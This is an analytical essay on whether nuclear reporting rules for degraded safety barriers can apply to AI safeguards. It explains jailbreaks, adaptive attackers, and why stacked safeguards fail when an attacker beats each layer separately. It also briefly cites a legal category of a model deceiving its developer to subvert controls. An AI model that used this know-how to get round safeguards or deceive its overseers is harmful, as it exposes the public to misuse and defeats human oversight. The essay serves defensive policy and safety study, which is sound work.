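# Adaptive attackers and the limits of comparing AI safeguards to nuclear safety barriers

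## Nuclear barriers, AI safeguards and the question of what to report

Nuclear power plants and advanced AI systems both depend on several layers of protection, none of them perfect. The most important layers in a nuclear plant are barriers, the physical structures that keep radioactive material in, while those in an AI system are safeguards, which are any measures that stop the system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. US regulations require the operator of a nuclear plant to tell the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when a barrier is seriously degraded, even if nothing has leaked. Some researchers propose a similar duty for AI developers, so that a government would learn of a weak safeguard before anyone is harmed.

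The nuclear reporting duty is difficult to apply to AI safeguards because the two kinds of protection tend to fail for different reasons. Steel corrodes and valves stick without anyone intending it, while AI safeguards mostly fail because someone looked for a way past them. How much of the duty still applies depends on details of both fields, starting with what the layers of protection are.

### The three barriers of a light-water reactor

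Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool fuel made of ceramic uranium pellets. When uranium atoms split, they leave fragments called fission products, many of them highly radioactive. The barriers are meant to keep these fragments away from people.

The first barrier is the cladding, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes as the sealed metal tubes that encase the fuel pellets. Much of the radioactive material never reaches the cladding. *Confining radioactivity*, a page from the French nuclear physics institute IN2P3, gives plutonium as an example of an element that stays trapped in the uranium oxide of the pellets. Gases and elements that the heat makes volatile do escape from the pellets, but the cladding holds them back, and a space at the top of each rod keeps the pressure from rising too far.

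The second barrier is the reactor coolant boundary, made up of a steel vessel nine inches to a foot thick and the pipes of the primary cooling system. If a fuel tube leaks, fission products enter the cooling water and stay in the system as long as the vessel and pipes don't leak. Most of them dissolve in the water or settle on cold pipe surfaces, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. The third barrier, the containment, is a building of heavily reinforced concrete and steel that surrounds the other two and must hold whatever escapes them in a serious accident.

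The NRC counts three barriers, while the MIT notes and the European Nuclear Society's *Safety barriers* count four because they treat the pellet as a separate barrier.

The arrangement of the barriers matters more for reporting. The European Nuclear Society describes them as connected in series, so radioactive material has to pass all of them to reach the outside. Damage to a single barrier therefore need not hurt anybody. *Containment Barriers*, a public guidance page from the Arizona Emergency Information Network, describes the loss of the cladding as a possible release into the reactor's own cooling system, with two barriers remaining. An operator can find and report a damaged barrier while the public is still safe.

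Plants also contain a lot of safety equipment that is not itself a barrier. The fuel needs constant cooling to stay intact, so each plant has several separate systems to supply water, and diesel generators in case the main power source fails. A stuck valve in one of these systems can threaten a barrier even if the barrier itself has no defects.

### The layers around an AI model

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers add safeguards at several points, some long before anyone uses the model.

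Refusal training is the best-known safeguard. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists both methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) and calls it an open question whether they can reliably deal with problems such as robustness. Developers can go further with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an inherent limit of this method, which is that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it.

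Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that an attacker has less to extract. They filter it from the training data, or they use "unlearning", further training that suppresses a particular capability. The Frontier Model Forum classes both methods as capability limitation.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that score text for signs of prohibited content while the system is in use. They can block a request on the way in or an answer on the way out. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a recent version in which a classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The classifiers read each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look innocent on its own. Screening in stages saves the developer the expense of running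 its best classifier on every message. The paper reports that the whole design cuts computing costs by a factor of 40 compared with a single classifier that reads every exchange. The system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, which matters because blocking too many harmless requests makes the product less useful.

When a classifier flags possible misuse, blocking is only one of the options. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "response steering", in which the company adds instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation to make its answer safer. Anthropic also looks for patterns of violations and can act against the account. This monitoring can detect misuse that no single exchange reveals, such as a user splitting a harmful task into small, innocent-looking pieces, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some forms of misuse remain hard to detect.

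Access limits are the last of the usual layers. A developer may release a model in stages, check customers' identities, or reserve the riskiest functions for vetted users.

These layers are less strictly sequential than a reactor's cladding, coolant boundary and containment. A harmful request to a chatbot must get past an input classifier, the model's own refusal and an output classifier in turn. Account monitoring, however, often works later, on logs, so it does not block the answer, which may already have gone out. It is still valuable because it limits how long an attacker can continue.

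### How a layer comes to be weak

Corrosion can build up on a valve's stem until the valve no longer opens when an operator turns the switch. Nobody intends this, and the corrosion builds up regardless of when the valve will be needed. Engineers can count how often valves of the same type stick, and regular tests will find most of the faulty ones.

The valve is in a degraded condition, which generally means that a barrier or safeguard protects less well than it is supposed to. The nuclear industry has a more exact definition. The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), a manual chapter for inspectors, defines a component as degraded when something has reduced its functional capability or its qualification. Becht's *Evaluation of Degraded and Nonconforming Conditions*, a guide from an engineering firm, quotes this definition.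 Its examples of causes are aging, erosion, corrosion, improper operation and maintenance, none of which involves someone trying to break the component.

The valve had probably been stuck for a while before the operator turned the switch. A weakness like this, which is present but has not yet been noticed or caused harm, is called a latent condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* depicts each layer of defence as a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, some of which are latent conditions, and the slices protect people as long as the holes do not line up.

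Suppose a thief learns to pick a lock by buying the same model and practising at home, trying techniques until one works. The owner's lock has not worn out, and testing it with the key every morning would reveal nothing wrong. But the thief can now open every lock of that model in the street, and he can teach a friend to do it.

A bypass of an AI safeguard is more like the picked lock. It is a way of getting an AI system to do what its safeguards should block, and most of the literature calls it a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the basic form, in which the attacker surrounds a forbidden request with additional text and the model answers what it would otherwise have refused. Some bypasses work for only one or a few requests, while a universal bypass works for a wide range of them. In the early days of ChatGPT, for example,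 users could attach the "Do Anything Now" prompt to almost any prohibited question and get an answer.

"A wide range" is vague, so testers have to choose a number. Perez and Sharma chose eight prohibited questions and looked for an attack that drew out answers to all eight in detail comparable to an undefended model's. No attack did so in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The result applies only to that system and that test, and it does not show how many attacks succeeded on fewer questions. CNAS notes that the testers did find non-universal bypasses.

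The thief in the example is an adaptive adversary, an attacker who studies a defence, learns from failed attempts and changes method in response. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, use the term for business competitors, military enemies and algorithms that can adapt, so the adversary need not be a person. With AI safeguards, both sides adapt. Developers train the model against known attacks, and attackers look for new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the outcome as a "cat and mouse" game in which modern systems remain vulnerable.

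Both fields face accidental failures and deliberate attacks. A faulty software update could switch off a classifier, much as a valve can stick in a nuclear plant. Nuclear plants also have to guard against saboteurs, a threat covered by separate security rules. Still, the nuclear reporting rules typically deal with equipment failures, whereas AI safeguards typically fail because someone has found a way around them.

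### Why people compare the two, and what they want reported

The comparison starts from defence in depth, which means stacking several layers of protection so that a failure in one does not become a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) traces the idea to safety-critical engineering in general and argues that AI needs it for the same reason: no single technique is dependable enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Two layers that each fail once in a hundred times will both fail together only once in ten thousand, provided their failures are independent. They may not be, because an attacker has every reason to look for a method that defeats both.

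Nuclear comparisons are common in writing about AI, although many concern bombs and arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four areas, including domestic safety regulation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a typical example from that area, argues that governments should test the layered safeguards of AI systems, just as reactors go through rigorous safety assessments before they start operating.

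Critics reply that AI is too different from nuclear technology for the comparison to help, because AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect and quick to change. Hatz accepts most of these differences but denies that they make the comparison worthless, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful. That seems right, but anyone who wants to copy a legal duty has to show that it would cover the right events in AI, although a general resemblance is enough for borrowing vocabulary.

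The duty in question is to report before harm occurs. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024) restates the nuclear rule, which covers any event or condition that results in the plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". In 2024, for example, a utility in Connecticut notified the NRC because the secondary containment at one of its plants had not been functional for eight hours, although there was no sign of a core meltdown, which is when the containment would have been needed.

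In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries treat this as a normal part of detection. The laws they survey mostly cover incidents only after harm has occurred. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that has led to death, serious harm or a comparable loss. California's SB 53 also includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A safeguard bypass that a researcher finds and nobody misuses appears to fall outside both definitions.

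Ortega (2025) proposes a way to close that gap in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which is also the source of the Connecticut case. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. One advantage of the scheme is that it settles much of what must be reported before an incident happens, when nobody is under pressure. Ortega admits that it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before the model is released.

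Ortega uses nuclear power as a template because a reactor accident and a future AI-assisted attack could each kill thousands of people within months. He infers that nuclear reporting rules are a promising model for AI. The similar scale of harm supports having some reporting regime, but it is much weaker evidence that the same events should trigger a report. That depends on how the protections fail, and very different kinds of failure can lead to similar death tolls. Ortega leaves open what evidence would show that an event had weakened a claim.

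In June 2026, a single reported bypass led to US government restrictions on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and to its withdrawal from public use. No standing process existed at the time for judging how serious the bypass was.

Whether the nuclear reporting duty can apply to AI safeguards depends partly on whether every discovered bypass counts as a latent degraded condition. The weakness is latent in that it existed before anyone found it, but the safeguard may not be degraded, because it may be working exactly as its developer built it. The answer affects how many reports the duty would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and a rule that treated each as a degraded barrier would produce more than 60,000 reports.

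It is also unclear whether criteria written for equipment failure fit AI safeguards at all. A nuclear engineer who calls a valve degraded is comparing what it can do now with what the plant's design requires. To judge an AI safeguard the same way, someone would first have to specify what it must do and against what kind of attacker.

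## How nuclear safety rules decide that a barrier is degraded

Nuclear plants do have a specification of this kind, called the design basis. It sets out what each safety system must do and what it must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or a break in a coolant pipe. Anyone judging a piece of equipment can compare it with that standard.

Operators judge the containment, for example, by how much it leaks in tests. Engineers calculate the highest pressure the building would reach in the accident its designers planned for, and the plant's licence sets a maximum leak rate at that pressure. A pipe through the containment wall may have one valve on the inside and one on the outside. Under the NRC's 2013 manual, *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, operators count only the smaller of the two valves' leaks, since whatever escapes has to get through both. If the inner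 valve leaks five litres a minute and the outer valve one, the pipe's leak rate counts as one litre a minute. If the total for all such paths exceeds the limit, the containment counts as seriously degraded, even if no accident has happened and nothing has escaped.

### The wording of the two regulations

The Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) sets out the reporting duty in two sections, 10 CFR 50.72, which requires telephone calls to the NRC, and 10 CFR 50.73, which requires written reports. The NRC revised the first and created the second in 1983, partly in response to the Three Mile Island accident. The calls let the agency act quickly or answer public concern. The written reports are for slower work, such as studying trends and recognising early signs of a more serious accident.

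The eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the government's online text of section 50.73, gives the wording in force on 16 July 2026. An operator must report any event or condition that resulted in the plant's condition, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded", or in "the nuclear power plant being in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded plant safety". Section 50.72(b)(3)(ii) has the same two criteria in the present tense.

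The operator has eight hours to call the NRC about a degraded barrier and sixty days to send the written report. For a declared emergency, the limit for the call is one hour. The NRC chose eight hours for degraded barriers because it may need to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. Both requirements also cover problems that have ended, if they existed within the three years before discovery.

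### What counts as serious

The regulations do not define "seriously" or "significantly", and a commenter objected to this when the NRC revised both sections in 2000. The agency replied in *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) that the examples in its guidance defined the terms well enough.

Those examples are in section 3.2.4 of the manual, which LaFlamme rewrote in a supplement in 2024. The first criterion applies to material problems, such as corrosion, that abnormally weaken or stress a barrier. Each example compares the barrier with a standard set before the problem arose.

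| Barrier | What the operator must report | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Too many failed rods, widespread or unusual failures, or an unexpected cause | The failures that the operator expected |
| Reactor coolant boundary: welds and metal | Flaws beyond the accepted size or type | The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) |
| Reactor coolant boundary: steam generator tubes | Tubes that are too weak or would leak too much in an accident | The technical specifications in the plant's licence |
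| Reactor coolant boundary: pressure when cold | Pressure too high for the temperature of the metal | Limits derived from federal rules on fracture toughness |
| Containment | Loss of function, or a leak rate above the limit | The technical specifications in the plant's licence |

A barrier can be in poor condition without being seriously degraded. For example, an operator can fail to repair steam generator tubes that are worn enough to need it without triggering a report. The test is whether the tubes would still hold, and leak little enough, in an accident.

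A few leaking fuel rods are normal, so the cladding is judged against the failures that experience has led people to expect. In one of LaFlamme's cases, measurements of the cooling water suggested that between 6 and 12 rods had failed. After the reactor shut down, radioactive iodine in the water rose from an average of 0.025 microcuries per millilitre to 11.45, more than 400 times as much. Inspectors found holes, mostly the size of a pinhole, in about 300 rods, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from a repair had stuck at the bottom of the assemblies and slowly rubbed through the cladding. The operator had to report this because the failures were so widespread and so far above the expected number, whereas six leaking rods with a familiar cause might not have required a report.

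### Conditions that nobody analysed

The second criterion is for plants in a state that the safety analysis did not cover. A typical example is gas in the pipes that carry cooling water. The operator need not report small pockets of gas that engineers have already shown to be harmless, but must report a build-up that could stop the water from removing enough heat from the core. The operator must also report gas in the lines to measuring instruments if it causes false readings, because staff could then misunderstand what the reactor is doing.

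Other examples involve redundancy. Safety systems usually consist of two or more "trains", parallel sets of equipment that can each do the job. Many of these systems must meet the single-failure criterion, which means they still work if any one part fails. An operator who discovers that such a system does not meet the criterion must report it, even if every part is currently working. Missing fire barriers must also be reported, but only if a single fire could now disable all the trains that shut the reactor down. No report is necessary if one train has lost its protective wrapping but another is safe in a different fire area.

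The NRC set this limit deliberately. When it wrote the rule in 1983, it pointed out that a plant nearly always has some component out of service for testing or repair, and that two unrelated components may well be out at the same time. That is technically an unanalyzed condition, but the NRC wanted reports only if the components served related functions or if the condition significantly compromised the plant's safety.

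Operators may use engineering judgment to decide such cases. The 2013 manual cites a Commission policy, also from 1983, that an operator in doubt should report. LaFlamme's version of section 3.2.4 keeps the passage on engineering judgment but omits the policy.

### When the clock starts

It is clear when the eight hours start if a pipe bursts, but not if a measurement looks strange, so LaFlamme defines "discovery" in two ways. If the problem is obvious, the eight hours start when it occurs or when someone finds it. If the operator first has to investigate whether the barrier is seriously degraded, they start when the investigation ends and confirms that it is.

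The 2013 manual and the 2024 supplement treat the same case differently. During a shutdown, an operator tested its fuel by "sipping", which detects radioactive material leaking from individual assemblies. The test showed 4 confirmed leaks and 12 possible ones, and the operator notified the NRC because the damage seemed widespread. Further tests showed that the 12 suspicious readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel, and the operator withdrew the report. The manual describes the withdrawal as appropriate. Under the supplement, the operator would not have had to notify the NRC, because it had not finished its evaluation.

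LaFlamme explains the change by saying that early reports of this kind often lead to retractions, which waste the time of both the operator and the NRC. But the change also gives the operator some control over when the clock starts. The supplement sets no deadline for the evaluation and requires only that it be commensurate with the potential safety significance of the problem. If an early analysis finds nothing wrong and a later one finds a problem, the clock starts with the later one. This is tolerable for a leaking fuel rod in a reactor that has already shut down, but it would be harder to accept if somebody could exploit the weakness during the evaluation.

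The supplement partly answered a broader request from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. In August 2018 the institute asked the NRC to remove all nonemergency notifications from 50.72, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). The change would have ended the eight-hour call about a degraded barrier but kept the written reports under 50.73. In 2021 the NRC agreed to consider the idea when it next revised its rules.

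That revision is unfinished. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency has merged it into a larger reform of reactor licensing and oversight, with a final rule planned for 23 November 2026. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations that would also apply to existing plants, as gHale (2026) reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. A proposal does not change the law, and the most recent amendment to 50.73 listed in July 2026 dated from 2007. On the NRC's timetable, the wording of both sections therefore still applies in October 2026. The industry has spent eight years trying to get rid of the eight-hour call, which is relevant to anyone who wants to copy it.

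### The dispute over single components

An earlier dispute, in 1999 and 2000, was about how small a defect can be and still deserve a report. Until then, operators had to report any condition outside the plant's design basis. The NRC wanted to drop this rule because it produced many reports about deviations that hardly affected safety.

The agency worried that it would lose some useful reports along with the trivial ones, so in July 1999 it proposed a new criterion for single components. The criterion would have required operators to report a degraded component if the defect significantly reduced the component's ability to perform its safety function and was of a kind that could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant.

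The NRC received 27 comment letters on its proposals, all but one from utilities and their organisations. Most commenters strongly objected to the component criterion. They argued that the other criteria would catch anything important, and that the terms "significantly degraded" and "similar components" were unclear. They also expected a lot of extra work, because a plant would have to examine every failure of a single component to decide whether to report it, and many of the resulting reports would have little to do with safety. These companies had an interest in lighter reporting requirements, but their objection to examining every failure seems fair, because a plant has a very large number of components and some of them are always faulty.

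Travers (2000) explained the compromise to the commissioners in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*. The final criterion, now 50.73(a)(2)(ix), applies to shared causes rather than individual components. Operators must report any single cause that could have prevented two or more trains in different systems from performing a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor or removing heat. They must report it in writing but not by telephone.

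The NRC insisted on this much because the other criteria left a gap. One covers problems that could disable a whole system, and another covers a single cause that disables trains meant to be independent. Neither would necessarily have covered a case in which two valves that close off pipes through the containment wall failed a test because the devices controlling their air supply had the wrong air gaps. The valves belonged to different systems, so perhaps neither system had lost its function. They also shared an electrical supply, so the plant's safety analysis had never assumed they were independent. But the same design mistake could affect other valves, at this plant or elsewhere.

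The new criterion came with two exclusions. An operator does not have to report an event that results from "normal and expected wear or degradation", such as bearings in two pumps that have worn about as much as expected. The criterion also does not cover a shared dependency that is a natural or expected consequence of the approved design. For example, if the plant's approved design shows two pumps in different systems running on the same power supply, the operator does not have to report the failure of that supply under this criterion.

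The regulation applies these exclusions only to the criterion for shared causes, but LaFlamme extends them to seriously degraded barriers and unanalyzed conditions. The supplement is guidance rather than law, but it describes what the NRC's staff will accept, so operators have good reason to rely on it.

The NRC expected fewer reports overall, and Travers argued that the remaining ones would have more to do with safety. The agency's experience with its earlier rule is relevant to AI, because a duty to report every departure from intended behaviour would be much like the old design basis criterion. Whether defects share a cause is a better test for reporting than whether a defect exists, but it works only if the operator understands the system well enough to know what its parts have in common.

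### Errors that were there from the start

Nuclear rules cover mistakes in design as well as random failure and wear, so design mistakes alone do not distinguish AI safeguards from nuclear barriers. Section 50.73 explicitly includes the discovery of inadequate design, analysis, fabrication and construction among the events that operators may have to report. The guidance on seriously degraded barriers is mostly about damaged material, but design errors can be reportable as unanalyzed conditions or under the criteria for safety functions and shared causes.

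One case of wear in LaFlamme's guidance involves the flanges that seal the openings where the machinery that moves the control rods passes through the reactor vessel. Workers at one plant found six of these flanges leaking. On one of them, about half of one section of the metal ring that holds the bolts had corroded away, and two of its four bolt holes no longer gripped their bolts. The gaskets had slowly deteriorated with age, which is normal, but the operator still had to report the damage because it violated the ASME code. The case shows that the exclusion for expected wear does not cover damage beyond what the code allows, even when the cause is ordinary.

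The NRC's notice from 2000 gives several examples of the other kind. The control panel of an emergency diesel generator might lack the supports it needs in an earthquake because of a mistake in design or construction. In an actual case, circuit breakers that had to work after a major loss of coolant were not qualified for the radiation they would then be exposed to. At another plant, wrongly wired containment valves stopped moving when they reached a certain position instead of when they were tightly shut, so they would have leaked.

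All of this equipment could be deficient without having deteriorated. The generator with the unsupported panel could pass every routine start-up test for thirty years, because those tests don't simulate an earthquake. Someone has to compare the equipment with its design basis to find the problem. These errors are latent conditions in the strict sense, and they are the closest nuclear equivalent to a weakness that an AI safeguard has had since the model's release.

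Some cases involve both. In one example from the NRC's notice, a valve had a crack through 75 per cent of its stem. The crack had grown over time, but it grew because someone had installed an unsuitable material years earlier. A valve in another system had a stem of the same material. The operator had to report a single cause that threatened two systems if the second valve was also badly cracked, or if routine maintenance would not have caught the cracking in time.

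Industry commenters tried to exclude harmless discoveries of this sort. They wanted the criterion for safety functions to apply only when a condition "is preventing" a system from working, and they called anything else speculation. The NRC kept the words "could have prevented" and explained that a condition counts if the system would have failed had the plant needed it. The operator does not have to assume a further random failure, which keeps the test manageable. Without this decision, the duty would not cover most design errors until an event such as an earthquake made the system fail.

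### What the criteria take for granted

All of these criteria depend on a written account of what the equipment is supposed to do. A condition can be called "unanalyzed" only if there is an analysis that doesn't cover it, and leaking rods can be compared with the "expected" number only if someone has specified that number. Similarly, a shared power supply is unremarkable only when an approved design shows it. The NRC no longer requires operators to report every departure from the design basis, but they still need the design basis to judge whether a departure matters. AI developers have no common equivalent, although Ortega's proposal for a national security case would push each of them to write something similar.

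The criteria also assume that the hazard does not react to the defence. The generator's unsupported panel did not make an earthquake more likely, and strengthening the cladding would not have changed the path of the debris that wore holes in the fuel rods. An operator can treat six leaking rods as normal because next year's debris will behave much like last year's, whatever anyone learns in the meantime.

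For the same reason, publishing the details of a failure does little harm. A written report must include the cause of the failure, how the part failed, and the manufacturer and model number of each failed component. The NRC releases these reports to the public. Other plants can then look for the same part in their own systems, and reading about corrosion does not make it spread faster. Publishing is riskier when a reader might use the information for an attack, and the 2013 manual refers acts of sabotage to separate regulations, 10 CFR Part 73.

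Third, the rules treat repair as straightforward. The manual treats the need for corrective action to restore a barrier's capability as a sign that its degradation is abnormal. If a failure has disabled a train of a safety system, the report must estimate how long it took to return the train to service, which assumes that the weakness ends at a definite time. At the plant with the corroded flange, workers replaced the damaged mechanism and put graphite gaskets of a new design on all six. The plant ended up somewhat better than before, and the leak, unlike an adaptive attacker, did not adjust to the repair.

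NRC staff also use the reports to estimate how reliable safety equipment is. Sometimes a safety system starts up without any real need, perhaps because a worker has dropped an electrical lead. The industry wanted to stop reporting these events, partly because they might alarm the public. The NRC replied that it had seen no such alarm and that it needed the data. Every unplanned start shows whether the equipment works when nobody has prepared it for a test. Estimating reliability this way is sensible for pumps and diesel generators, since their past performance is a reasonable guide to how often they will fail.

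## Why failure probabilities mislead when an attacker chooses the input

Engineers usually measure how often safety equipment fails by its probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the plant needs the equipment to work, such as a power cut for a standby generator. A generator with a probability of 0.01 will fail to start in about one power cut out of a hundred. A developer can similarly say that an AI safeguard, such as a classifier, misses one harmful request in a hundred, but that figure predicts little once someone is trying to get past the classifier.

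### What the probability measures

Real demands on safety equipment are usually too rare for engineers to count the failures, so they calculate the share of time during which the equipment would not work. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) describes this approach, which belongs to IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) gives a simple version of the formula:

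PFD = λτ / 2

Here PFD is the probability of failure on demand, λ is the rate at which the equipment develops dangerous faults, and τ is the time between tests. Suppose a valve sticks once in 50 years on average, so λ is 0.02 per year, and workers test it once a year. The formula gives a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 0.01. It divides by two because the valve can stick at any point between two tests, so on average it has been stuck for half a year when workers find out. The approximation works only if λτ is much smaller than 1.

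A fault counts towards a system's unavailability from the moment it exists, even if nobody knows about it. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) simulated the effect of this for a control system that protects a nuclear plant. Under one set of assumptions, the system was unavailable 0.054 per cent of the time, but only 0.0004 per cent when counting from the point at which faults were detected, so almost all of the unavailability came from faults that had not yet been found.

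The formula includes the fault rate and the test interval but nothing about the demand. This is reasonable when demands do not depend on the state of the equipment. A coolant pipe, for example, is no more likely to burst when the valve is stuck. But a saboteur who learned that the valve was stuck would attack that week, and the valve would be certain to fail even though it is stuck only 1 per cent of the time.

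With a classifier, the kind of demand matters more than the timing. Its overall failure probability is a weighted average:

Q = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Each p is the share of harmful requests of a given kind, and each f is the chance that the classifier misses a request of that kind. Suppose 99 per cent of harmful requests are plainly worded and the classifier catches all of them, while 1 per cent have an unusual form and the classifier misses all of them. Q, the overall miss rate, is then 1 per cent. But a user who knows about the unusual form and always uses it will succeed every time. The miss rate rises for this user even though the classifier is unchanged, because the rate also depends on which requests people send.

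The chance that nuclear equipment fails can also depend on the kind of demand, as with the diesel generator that would fail only in an earthquake, but engineers can look up how common earthquakes are.

### From chance to search

An attacker does not draw requests at random from what other users send. He looks for one that works, and he can keep looking. If each try has the same probability q of success and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in N tries is:

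1 − (1 − q)^N

The term (1 − q)^N is the chance that all N tries fail. If q is 1 per cent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 tries and a 99 per cent chance in 500. A safeguard that blocks 99 per cent of attempts therefore offers little protection against someone who can make 500 of them. After the first success, the attacker can reuse the request or share it, so a failure that was rare during the search can become almost certain for anyone who has a copy.

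The formula overestimates some attackers' chances of success. Someone who sends the same request 500 times, or 500 versions with trivial differences, has not made 500 independent tries, because whatever stopped one will probably stop the rest. A developer may also close the account long before the 500th try.

Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success, q, underestimates the risk from an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker learns about the defence from each failed attempt, so q rises over time. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by 5 per cent of its current value. The attacker then has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with about 10 per cent if he learned nothing. No real attacker learns at such a steady rate, but even slow learning soon matters more than the starting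 value of q, which is all that a one-off test of the safeguard measures.

For the same reason, researchers distrust tests that use a fixed list of known attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that existing attacks were developed against existing defences, so they may well fail against a new defence for reasons that have little to do with its strength. Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, treats fixed attacks as a useful baseline that often fails to reflect how a resourceful attacker would adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks beat 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the 12 were originally reported to have failure rates near zero.

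Published defences are often single mechanisms, whereas companies stack several layers. The question is how much the stacking helps.

### Three layers against chance and against an attacker

Suppose an AI system has three layers, each of which misses 1 per cent of ordinary harmful requests. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the same request is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

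Nuclear engineers have distrusted this kind of multiplication for decades because of common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent layers fail for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with leading work on the problem, beginning with the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

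The beta-factor model is the simplest way to account for common causes of failure. According to PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model*, β is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group of components at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the model in a risk handbook alongside more elaborate ones.

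If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), such as little training in the same rare language, the chance that this cause defeats all three layers is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The chance that all three fail independently is 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009, or less than one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure for fully independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce it, since the shared cause would defeat that layer too.

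All of this still concerns ordinary requests. For the attacker, assume instead that one attempt in 1,000 beats any given layer. How many attempts he needs on average depends on whether he can deal with the layers one at a time:

| What the attacker has to do | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Beat all layers in the same attempt, by independent means | 1 billion attempts | 1 trillion attempts |
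| Find a weakness that all layers share (β = 0.1) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Beat each layer separately and combine the results | 3,000 | 4,000 |

Each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1,000 if he must beat all the layers at once, but adds only 1,000 attempts if he can beat them one at a time. Similarly, a lock with three dials of ten digits each has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click into place needs at most 30 tries.

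The low figure of 3,000 assumes that the attacker can tell whether he has beaten a particular layer, that what worked against a layer keeps working when he reuses it, that the three solutions don't interfere with each other when combined, and that nobody interrupts him. It also ignores the attacker's learning, which would reduce the number further. A real system will probably meet only some of these conditions, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the extremes. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that layered safeguards built from openly available models stopped every ordinary attack on a set of highly dangerous requests, but failed on 71 per cent of that set when the attack was designed for the layering.

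Given this arithmetic, developers probably gain most by making it harder for an attacker to defeat the layers one at a time. If a system gives the same refusal whichever layer acted, the attacker cannot tell which one stopped him. Developers can also avoid offering a layer as a separate product on which people can practise. Forcing an attacker to make more attempts gives account monitoring more chances to catch him, even if no layer becomes stronger. The drawbacks are that honest users whose requests the system wrongly refuses will not learn why, and outside researchers will find it harder to discover which layer needs work.

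If reports on AI safeguards were as detailed and public as the nuclear ones, attackers could learn from them which layer had failed and how, which is the information that makes 3,000 attempts enough. The regulator may well need those details, but it would have to keep them confidential until the developer had fixed the problem, and perhaps longer if other companies used a similar layer.

### The dispute over correlated failures

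Most writing on defence in depth for AI treats correlation between the layers as the main threat. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* illustrates this with ten techniques that each have a 0.1 probability of failure. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques are useless. The paper compares seven techniques with seven conditions under which they might fail and tentatively concludes that many of these conditions affect several techniques at once. It recommends that researchers often favour a technique that fails in unusual ways over a more reliable one that fails together with the rest.

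The paper is about alignment techniques, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing harm of its own accord. It does not cover monitoring or companies' filters against misuse. But its reasoning about correlation applies more broadly, and so does an objection raised against it.

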